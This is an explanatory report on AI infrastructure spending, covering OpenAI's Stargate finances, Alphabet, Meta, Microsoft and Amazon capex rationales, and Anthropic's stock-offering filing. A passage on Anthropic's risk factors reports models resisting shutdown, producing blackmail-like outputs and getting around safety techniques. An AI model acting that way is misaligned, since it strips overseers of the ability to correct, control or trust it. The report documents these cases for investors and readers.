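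Three days after the livestream, the investor Brad Gerstner released a podcast in which he asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could make $1.4 trillion of commitments. Altman answered that revenue was well above $13 billion, according to Ma (2025).

Altman gave a fuller answer on X on 6 November, during a dispute over whether OpenAI wanted the government to guarantee its debt. ITPro quotes him as saying that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year. To grow from $20 billion to even $200 billion in five years, revenue would have to rise by about 58% every year.

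Altman expected the money to come from sales to businesses, consumer devices, robotics, scientific discovery and renting out compute as an "AI cloud", according to CIOL (2025). OpenAI might also sell more shares or borrow. It already sold to businesses, and it had announced devices but not sold any. Scientific discovery was the most speculative item on the list and the closest to Pachocki's research goals. On the livestream, Altman had said that $1.4 trillion would require revenue of hundreds of billions a year, mainly from businesses and consumers, not counting whatever AI might earn from science.

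So the explanation doesn't strictly depend on automated research. But revenue in the "hundreds of billions" would leave little profit after compute costs. If all 30 gigawatts ran at once, compute alone would cost about $280 billion a year on the five-year assumption above, before staff costs. To make a profit, OpenAI would need either very rapid growth in ordinary sales or a new kind of product.

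Altman also cited demand as a reason for building so early. Data centers take years to build, and OpenAI was already limiting how much customers could use its products and delaying new features. He thought having too little compute was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much. He wrote that if he was wrong, the market should deal with it and the government shouldn't rescue the company. But Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to OpenAI that she was concerned the company was laying the groundwork for government guarantees, and described its partnerships as speculative and based on debt.

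The explanations are compatible but emphasize very different things. The president's audience heard about jobs, cures and China. SoftBank's shareholders heard that superintelligence would produce a few enormous winners. People who follow AI research heard about automated researchers, and people who asked where the money would come from heard about sales. This last group had the best reason to press for numbers, and the numbers they received did not include superintelligence.

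Belief in superintelligence still affects the plan through its financing. One of Altman's tests for the 30 gigawatts was how much capital OpenAI could raise, and one of its largest investors, Masayoshi Son, says he was born to bring about superintelligence. If investors like Son gave up their belief in it, OpenAI could afford fewer gigawatts even if it kept all its customers.

### What was running in 2026

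By April 2026, fifteen months after the launch, only the Abilene site was running, and the other six were still under development. Epoch AI put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, with four of its eight buildings in operation and the rest due by the end of September.

The sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At gives a lower figure of two buildings with about 103 megawatts each. Much of the difference arises because the newsletter counts only the power that reaches the computers, while Epoch AI also counts cooling, lighting and other uses. For another hot Texas site, Epoch AI multiplies computer power by about 1.4 to get the total. This would turn 103 megawatts into about 147, close to Epoch AI's figure of 150 for a building at Abilene. The two sources therefore roughly agree on the size of each building but disagree on whether two or four were running.

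If all seven sites are completed, they will have more than 9 gigawatts of capacity and as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Their capacity would be less than a third of the 30 gigawatts OpenAI plans. The rest depends on contracts elsewhere, including with Microsoft and Amazon.

Some of the plans have already changed. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but declined the extra space early in 2026 (The Information, 2026), and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Microsoft wanted the capacity and OpenAI said it would put its own elsewhere, so the change is weak evidence of falling demand. In Georgia, a dispute with the utility delayed OpenAI's plans for a $20 billion data center that would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

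The New Mexico site, the largest of the seven, has had trouble with power. In July, SemiAnalysis warned that problems supplying gas to its fuel cells could delay it by a year or two. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that Oracle told its partners at the site in September that power might come late, but said it was keeping to its opening date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still gives late 2028 as the date the site will reach its planned size. Nothing was online at Milam County in July either.

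Power is a recurring problem because Stargate's developers chose to generate much of their own. They had good reason to, since the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, and Ohio's largest utility had stopped taking requests. Epoch AI expected on-site gas plants to save time but cost more. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also reports higher costs, but it finds that the sites are taking longer than competitors'.

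The experience in Shackelford County gives Cleanview some support. Construction there was well under way by October 2026, and the developer planned to hand over the first building by the end of the year. But the gas plant's original permit covered less than half of what the campus needs, and Texas did not approve a larger one, for 2.6 gigawatts, until 19 November, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who had just been elected governor, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new rules were in place, so a few months' delay could have become much longer.

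OpenAI still leased a 10-gigawatt campus in August from SB Energy, SoftBank's power and data center subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease covers more capacity than all seven Stargate sites combined.

### The revised totals

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for compute, which looks like a retreat from $1.4 trillion. In July it reportedly raised this to $750 billion by 2030 to give its models an edge as developers competed for compute (Hess 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). The figure in an investor presentation that month was $856 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

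Most of the apparent retreat probably comes from counting fewer years. The $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033, whereas the $600 billion and $750 billion targets stop in 2030. In November, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated that OpenAI's disclosed contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030, with spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. If spending then stayed at that peak for two more years, the total by 2033 would be almost $1.2 trillion, much closer to $1.4 trillion than to $600 billion. That total is the most his estimate allows, and it assumes that every project goes ahead on time.

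The schedule also puts most of the cost after March 2028, so OpenAI should know whether it has its automated researcher before the largest bills are due.

OpenAI is spending more than it earns. It was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The July presentation projected a total of $278 billion, which is less than earlier projections but still about a third of the compute bill. Investors and lenders have to supply that money, and they can't judge from customers' current orders whether they will get it back.

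In November 2026, after Democrats won the midterm elections and investors feared tighter rules on data centers, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would keep expanding its data centers. She cited the need to "keep investing to meet customer demand", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). She was answering a question about politics, and the possibility of automating AI research is unlikely to win over local opponents of a data center. In the same week, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). OpenAI could well keep building while expecting less capacity than it had hoped for.

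### Was the money there?

On the day of the launch, Elon Musk wrote on X that Stargate's backers didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong. Musk had a conflict of interest, since he owned a rival AI developer and was suing OpenAI, but others had doubts too. When OpenAI later announced another data center deal with Oracle under the Stargate name, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that the venture still existed in name only, "and just barely".

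The partners' progress by April 2026 partly supports the doubters. Spending $500 billion evenly over four years would have meant about $155 billion by then. Epoch AI estimates that the Milam County site will cost $32.5 billion for about 1.2 gigawatts, or $27 billion a gigawatt, and the industry range given earlier goes up to $60 billion. At those rates, the 0.6 gigawatts running at Abilene would have cost between $16 billion and $36 billion. The partners had also spent money on unfinished sites, but foundations and steel frames cost much less than chips. It is hard to see how the partners could have spent $100 billion "immediately".

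But Musk was wrong if he meant that nobody would pay. Seven sites are under development, most with heavy construction under way, and in April Epoch AI thought there was enough time to finish them by 2029. The money has come from a wider group than the four companies that announced the venture, much of it through Oracle. Specialist developers such as Crusoe and Vantage put up buildings. Oracle was due to own the computers at five of the sites and SoftBank those at the other two. OpenAI uses them all, and some of its suppliers have also invested in it.

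This arrangement puts most of the debt on companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI generally starts paying when a site delivers capacity, but the companies building the site have to buy land, equipment and chips before that. If the site opens a year late, OpenAI starts paying a year later, while the companies that borrowed to build it still owe interest. Oracle is the most exposed, because its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, which could be close to half of Oracle's $664 billion order book. Oracle's lenders therefore depend partly on OpenAI's ability to pay.

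杨 reports that Bernstein thinks these contracts pose little near-term danger to the largest cloud companies. Bernstein worries more about what would happen to smaller firms that rent out AI computers and rely on expensive borrowing if compute stopped being scarce. Some strain was already visible by October, when SB Energy put off selling shares to the public. SB Energy is building the Milam County site and had just leased OpenAI its 10-gigawatt campus.

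## What Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon told their shareholders

Most of OpenAI's data centers are on other companies' balance sheets. The four companies that spend the most on their own data centers are publicly traded, and their executives have to explain the spending to analysts every quarter. From 2025 to late 2026, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon mostly cited customer demand, while Meta gave superintelligence as a reason. A Google executive made the bluntest statement that the industry is betting on self-improving AI, but he made it at a university conference, not to shareholders.

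### Sekhon's remarks at Berkeley

Jasjeet Sekhon is chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he joined in April 2026 from the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1 August he spoke about recursive self-improvement at the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley with Dawn Song, a computer scientist who had just joined Meta's superintelligence unit. Song asked him whether the data center boom was sustainable.

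Lightsource (2026), a purchasing-software company whose founder was in the audience, quotes Sekhon's answer from the video. He called the boom "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made", bigger than the Apollo program, the Manhattan Project or the internet. He said only the railroads had cost more, and he didn't count them as a scientific bet because people already knew how to build them. Lightsource checked the comparison with Apollo, which cost about $309 billion in today's money over thirteen years. The big four and Oracle now spend that much in about five months.

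Sekhon also said that AI revenue doesn't sustain the capital spending. If it did, "it wouldn't be a scientific bet -- it would just be a commercial reality". He warned of an "AI air pocket", in which companies spend the money but the revenue doesn't follow. But he said AI developers seemed to have found a way to "turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence", and he expected them to keep building as long as more compute kept producing better models.

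Sekhon's remark about RSI made the news, and its wording changed as it spread. The Information's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* (Efrati, 2026) quoted him as calling RSI a "key part of the investment thesis". The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* credited The Information but printed "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis". 鲍's Chinese-language article *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* called it the "core investment logic" of the whole industry's spending. Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026) also uses "core", in a summary that gets Sekhon's name wrong.

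The difference matters because "key part" leaves room for other reasons, such as cloud sales, while "core" leaves little. Efrati's version came first and the others seem to derive from it, so "key part" is the safest reading. Efrati's headline goes further than the quotation by calling the spending "actually" a bet on RSI. Lightsource's account also fits the milder reading, since it describes a bet that better models will keep attracting money for the next round of building, with RSI making progress even faster. The organisers list a video of the session in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

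According to a repost of Efrati's full article, Sekhon said that today's models show only "precursors" of RSI, much as engineers once used steam engines to make the next steam engine. He expected RSI itself within a couple of years and thought it unwise to bet against it. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at the same summit that it might come in 2027 or 2028, as 鲍 reports. If they are right, companies that buy chips with a six-year life in 2026 would have about four years to profit from RSI before those chips wear out.

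But people at DeepMind don't all use the term the same way. In late November its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the lab's faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is close to what Sekhon had called a precursor. If that counts as RSI, it has already arrived, yet by Rijo's figures Alphabet was still spending more on capital projects than its operations brought in. The investment thesis depends on the stronger kind, in which AI does nearly all the research.

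Investors have some reason to discount Sekhon's remarks, which come from a single conference talk. He was talking about the industry, had been at Google for about four months, and doesn't set Alphabet's budget. But he was admitting something inconvenient for his employer, and an executive has little reason to invent a shortfall in revenue.

### What Alphabet had told investors ten days earlier

Alphabet held its second-quarter earnings call on 22 July. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), the published version of the chief executive's remarks, covers cloud customers, the order backlog and the shortage of computing capacity. It doesn't mention superintelligence or RSI. Pichai said AI coding tools had put one Chrome browser team on track to do two years' work in three months, but he presented this as an example of faster product development.

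Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, raised the year's capital spending forecast by $15 billion. She said the main reason was faster delivery of capacity to meet growing demand, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). When an analyst asked what limits she put on future spending, she said Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw an attractive return.

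Google had given the same explanation a year earlier, when its forecast was less than half as large. In July 2025, Pichai tied the spending to growth and demand from cloud customers, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai* (2025). techyes quotes Ashkenazi as saying that a rise to $85 billion was "primarily to meet cloud customer demand".

Pichai mentioned AGI in the 2026 call when an analyst asked how Google divided its own AI chips, called TPUs, between outside customers and itself. He said the first priority was having enough chips to "compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development", which he called the foundation for everything the company does. Google then balances what is left between its own products and its cloud customers.

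Alphabet's shortage of capacity is partly its own doing. If research takes the first chips, customers run short sooner. New data centers then meet customer demand, but Alphabet would need fewer of them if it weren't trying to build AGI. An executive could truthfully attribute the same purchase to customer demand or to the pursuit of AGI.

Google Cloud made an operating profit of $8.8 billion in the quarter, and its profit margin rose from 20.7% to 35.6% in a year. But Alphabet reports its shared AI research in a separate category, which lost $5.8 billion. None of that research is charged to Google Cloud, which makes selling AI to businesses look more profitable than it is. Only part of the cost belongs there, though, because some of the research improves Search.

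Sekhon and Ashkenazi don't necessarily disagree, because he was talking about current revenue and she was talking about returns over many years. Rough arithmetic supports her view, at least for Alphabet. Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter was about $11 billion higher than a year earlier, or $45 billion at an annual rate. Alphabet's $200 billion of capital spending adds about $25 billion a year in depreciation, assuming the same mix of equipment and buildings as in the earlier estimate for a gigawatt. Electricity and staff add to that cost, and some of the revenue growth is unrelated to AI. Still, one more year of similar growth would cover a good part of these costs without superintelligence. Alphabet also expects to turn just over half of its $514 billion July backlog into revenue within two years, or about $130 billion a year, compared with a current annual rate of $99 billion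 for the whole cloud division.

Google is also backing automated research through Discovery Loop, a company that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start in early August. Discovery Loop aims to automate machine-learning research, beginning with its own AI. Google is supplying money and computing power, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. If Discovery Loop pays for that computing, the payments will look like ordinary cloud demand in Alphabet's results.

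### Meta's case for building early

Meta sells little cloud capacity, so it can't point to a backlog of cloud customers. On 14 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the company would invest "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute to build superintelligence". He said the Prometheus site in Ohio would provide a gigawatt in 2026, and the Hyperion site in Louisiana could grow to five gigawatts over several years. At $40 to $60 billion a gigawatt, a full-sized Hyperion alone would cost $200 to $300 billion.

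Two weeks later, on the day of Meta's second-quarter results, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. Meta's shareholders had therefore been hearing about the idea for a year by the summer of 2026, when Efrati says recursive self-improvement (RSI) first entered companies' public rhetoric. Efrati may be right about the term itself.

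Asked about the danger of a bubble on the Access podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five, he said, the company would be poorly positioned for what he considered the most important technology in history.

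On the October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would have the computers ready if superintelligence came early. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra capacity in its existing business, which he said could profitably use much more compute than it had. In the worst case, Meta would build more slowly for a while until it needed all the capacity it already had.

The plan depends heavily on the second case. Facebook and Instagram use compute to run AI models that predict which posts will keep users scrolling and which ads they will respond to. Larger models can predict this better, so Meta can earn more from the same number of ads. On a July 2025 call with analysts, it reported that better models had raised ad conversions (purchases and other actions that follow an ad) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. But finance chief Susan Li said on the same call that she didn't expect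 chatbots and other generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue in 2025 or 2026.

Meta's advertising business can probably absorb one year of overbuilding data centers, but several in a row would be much harder. Meta forecasts about $140 billion of capital spending for 2026. With the same asset lives as in the Alphabet estimate, that adds about $17 billion of depreciation a year, or 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The new computers would have to improve advertising enough to raise revenue by around 9% just to cover their depreciation, and another year of spending at this level would add a similar amount. Meta's revenue has been growing much faster than that, so such an increase is conceivable, but its costs have been growing even faster, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the revenue growth came from more compute.

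### Microsoft and Amazon point to their orders

Andy Jassy has described Amazon's spending as a response to orders and other signs of demand. He told analysts in February 2025 that AWS doesn't buy equipment unless it sees "significant signals of demand". In his shareholder letter that April, he wrote that AWS pays for data centers and chips up front and earns the money back over many years, so when demand grows quickly, spending rises before the cash comes in. By the second quarter of 2026, AWS's revenue was growing 37% a year and its operating margin was 39%.

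Microsoft has spoken more about shortages. Lightsource reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of orders for its cloud service, Azure, that it couldn't fill because it lacked buildings with power. Nadella said in autumn 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. The unfilled orders are good evidence that customers want more computing, but they aren't a reason to buy more chips before the buildings are ready, because stored chips become obsolete without earning anything.

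Microsoft's shortage is partly its own doing. It gave some of its newly installed AI chips to its Copilot products and researchers rather than to Azure. In January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that Azure would have grown more than 40% in the latest quarter, instead of 39%, if it had received all of them.

Hood made a stronger argument on the same call when she said that customers had already contracted for many of the new chips for most of the chips' useful lives. A company with such contracts doesn't need a view about superintelligence as long as its customers can pay. OpenAI, one of the largest customers, doesn't yet earn enough to cover its commitments. Amazon has a similar problem because it too was helping to fund a developer that rents its computers. It had finished investing $50 billion in OpenAI by the end of July.

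The revenue that Microsoft and Amazon attribute to AI is still small compared with their capital budgets. According to Lightsource, Microsoft's AI sales were running at $37 billion a year and Amazon's at more than $25 billion. Together that is about a sixth of the $390 billion they expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because this year's sales come from computers bought in earlier years and some of the spending isn't for AI. But AI sales would still need to grow very fast for several years to catch up with the spending.

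Neither Microsoft nor Amazon made superintelligence its main argument to shareholders, though both use such language elsewhere. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business. Nine months earlier, Nadella had told Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would rather see the world economy growing at 10% a year. Amazon named its model-building group after AGI. But according to Berkeley RDI, Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, described AI infrastructure as "a systems problem" at the summit where Sekhon called the boom a scientific bet.

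### Why a company might build for something it doubts

Zuckerberg's argument can hold even if superintelligence is unlikely, provided that missing it would hurt a company much more than overbuilding would. A company that builds too little might lose its whole business to a rival, which would be worse than wasting some money on excess capacity.

Competition strengthens the case for spending. In this invented example, two equally large companies are each deciding whether to spend an extra $200 billion on data centers. Both think there is only a 15% chance that superintelligence arrives while the computers still work. If it doesn't, a company that built can recover half the money by reselling or reusing the capacity, so it loses $100 billion. If it does, the computers earn back their cost, and if only one company built, it also takes $1 trillion of business from the other. The table shows the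 first company's average gain or loss.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −$85bn | +$65bn |
| Company holds back | −$150bn | $0 |

Building is the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both build, even though each thinks there is an 85% chance of wasting the money. Each then expects to lose $85 billion, whereas neither would lose anything if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, building is the better choice whenever the chance of superintelligence is above about 9%.

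Spending is a poor guide to what executives believe, because each company might be building only out of fear that one of the others is right to expect superintelligence. An agreement to limit spending would save all four money, but competition law would make one difficult, and each company would be tempted to cheat.

### Does this justify any sum?

The obvious objection is that this argument can justify almost any budget. With the numbers above, a company should be willing to spend up to about $350 billion, or more than $1 trillion if the business at risk is worth $3 trillion. An executive who says the company's survival is at stake can always assume a loss large enough to outweigh the cost. Weak sales wouldn't count against the argument, because it doesn't depend on sales.

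The argument is also much weaker for the last dollar than for the first. A company that spends $150 billion instead of $200 billion still has a chance of winning. Suppose the last $50 billion would reduce its chance of losing the $1 trillion by one percentage point if superintelligence arrived. If the chance of superintelligence arriving is 15%, the expected benefit is $1.5 billion, compared with about $21 billion in expected waste. The asymmetry can therefore justify a large data center program, but not necessarily one as large as a company actually has.

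Defenders of the spending reply that overbuilding wastes less than it seems to, because a company can use or resell the spare capacity. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that other companies had already asked to use Meta's computers, and that Meta could agree if it built too much. Market conditions in 2026 support his claim so far. Google was renting capacity from outside suppliers because it couldn't build quickly enough, and SpaceX was charging its tenants well above the usual rent.

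That market might not exist when Meta needs it. If companies all built for the same forecast and it was wrong, they would find out at about the same time and all have computers to rent out. Nadella made this point to Patel in February 2025, when he said he expected the industry to overbuild and was happy to be leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028 because prices would have come down. If the spare computers were worth nothing, a company in the table whose rival was building would expect to lose $170 billion by building too and $150 billion by holding back, so it would do better to hold back. The case for building at a 15% chance therefore depends on how much the computers would sell or rent for in a glut, which prices during a shortage don't reliably indicate.

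Ashkenazi said spending would slow if it didn't offer an attractive return, Sekhon if more compute stopped producing gains, and Jassy if signs of demand weakened. None of them gave a number, so a shareholder couldn't easily tell when a company had passed its own limit.

The asymmetry also depends on the company being able to afford to be wrong. Meta and Alphabet could write off $100 billion and still have very profitable advertising businesses. Oracle's capital spending was 174% of its operating cash flow, according to Reuters figures that Lightsource cites. For a company that borrows on that scale, building too much could be as dangerous as building too little.

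## What AI companies wrote in their stock-offering documents

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the form is the prospectus, in which the company sets out its accounts, contracts, plans and risks. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 26 October that it had filed a Form S-1, and amended it three times in the next three weeks.

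Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the registration statement is false about something important, or misleading because of something important it leaves out. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care. An investor misled by a conference talk has a much harder case, and normally has to prove the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

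Companies face less legal risk for wrong forecasts than for misstated facts. Buyers can sue Anthropic if it misstates its revenue, but they have little to sue over if it honestly predicts that AI will cure cancer and turns out to be wrong, especially if it surrounded the forecast with warnings. Because warnings offer this protection, lawyers include every one they can think of, so a company may not expect all the dangers it lists as risk factors. But American courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened, so a change from "may" to "has" in a risk factor deserves more attention than most of the risk factors.

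### What Anthropic said about AI building AI

Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is a claim about the present, so Anthropic would be liable if it were false. It appears in a warning that misaligned models, which don't pursue the goals their developers intended, could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into future models.

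*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of another risk factor. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration in time. It also said it might "imminently meet" a threshold for AI-driven progress set by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

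The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering causes a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress. The policy has a second test, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to passing the second test.

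The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has seen from current ones. It didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who examined Anthropic's internal data think its models are already improving about twice as fast as before. But a doubled pace could come from better research tools and then level off, while the investment argument depends on the gains continuing to compound.

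IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese report on the first amendment, quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. The company was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in charge. Human oversight would slow the loop, so Anthropic might choose to give up some of the payoff that optimistic investors are counting on.

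Shareholders could do little to change that choice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can appoint most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

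### Is "closing the loop" the business plan?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

The fear of losing fits the race described in the previous section, in which a company builds because its rivals might. But it is normal for a prospectus to warn that the company will fail unless it succeeds at something, and Anthropic has a large business that doesn't depend on closing the loop. Usage-based charges made up 83% of its 2025 revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing. Anthropic's commitment to human oversight also fits poorly with a plan that depends on removing people from the loop.

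Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as an addition to its existing business. Willison transcribed a video from the investor tour Anthropic began on 10 November, the same day it announced it had met the threshold. In the video, co-founder Tom Brown said the company cares about "total effective compute", which is its physical computing capacity multiplied by the gains from better methods. If a new method cuts the compute needed to train a model by three quarters, 25 units of capacity can do the work of 100. Brown said these gains multiply one another and are hard for rivals to copy. He said that as Anthropic approached recursive self-improvement, Claude would find them "entirely by itself", and they would come faster and faster.

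This is a better argument for data centers than just claiming that superintelligence is coming, but it assumes that better methods make chips more valuable instead of replacing them, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish. Brown was also describing a future gain. The current advantage that Anthropic described to investors came from methods its people had found with Claude's help and from being able to use four families of chips. Calling self-improvement the "core business plan" therefore seems too strong, but Anthropic did tell investors that it was part of how the company would stay ahead.

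### The essay that followed the confidential filing

A company can show the SEC a draft of its stock-offering document before publishing it. Anthropic announced on 1 June, in a notice of a few sentences, that it had done so. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. The essay describes a future stage called "closing the loop", dated "20XX?", when Claude continuously improves itself.

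The essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark contains a case for buying compute. They argue that most AI progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that tools and resources determine how many experiments a developer can run. They say running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. They admit that a shortage of chips or electricity could stall progress, but think this is unlikely.

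Some observers suspected from the timing that the essay was a sales pitch. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI the previous month with a valuation of $965 billion. The essay gave potential investors new figures on how much more Anthropic's staff were producing, and suggested that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of using safety to slow its rivals through regulation, which Anthropic denies.

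The essay's call for a pause also committed Anthropic to little. Under its proposal, AI developers would stop only if several leading ones, in several countries, agreed to do so on the same terms. Nolan thought such an agreement was unlikely when so many of them were preparing to sell shares. In February Anthropic had dropped its own promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

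But Favaro and Clark play down their most impressive figures, which is odd for a pitch. They report that engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, then call this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". They also think the real benefit was smaller than the fourfold increase that researchers estimated in a staff poll, and say that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Investors might not welcome the rest of the message either. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a request for developers, including Anthropic, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers, who could restrict its business.

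The later filings suggest that Anthropic believed what it wrote. If the essay had been mere promotion, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have removed or weakened its main claim in the prospectus, but they strengthened it twice in November. Sceptics reply that a prospectus is also promotional, as IT之家 notes, and that the 10 November announcement rests on forecasts, which are hard to sue over. The 2 November admission is better evidence, because a company that sells itself on safety gains little by telling investors that it didn't notice at the time that its research had sped up.

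Anthropic could be sincere in its warnings and still have a sales motive. People who believe that AI may soon build its own successors have reason to fear the company's technology and also to buy its shares, so the company could benefit from the attention.

### The warning about catastrophe

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says people inside the company share this concern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The risk factors fill about 94 pages, though many deal with ordinary matters such as competition and regulation.

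Some of the warnings describe behavior that has already occurred. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) quotes one in which Anthropic says that models, including its own, have shown self-preserving behavior, such as attempts to resist shutdown and outputs resembling blackmail. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure whether they are aligned.

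Mowshowitz, who worries about existential risk, thinks the filing downplays the danger. He says Anthropic discusses it briefly and presents alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A reporter used to normal prospectuses thought the same text was perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public.

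Anthropic also says that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders would then lose some or all of their investment. An investor estimating the payoff from automated research should therefore leave out cases where it succeeds technically but ends in a disaster or a government shutdown. So the probability p in the earlier break-even calculation is smaller than the probability that AI automates AI research.

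### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) with growth rates from Hobart.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0bn | 48% | — |
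| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | 132% | −$1.7bn |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter loss. It recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations, and it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year contracts for the same capacity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

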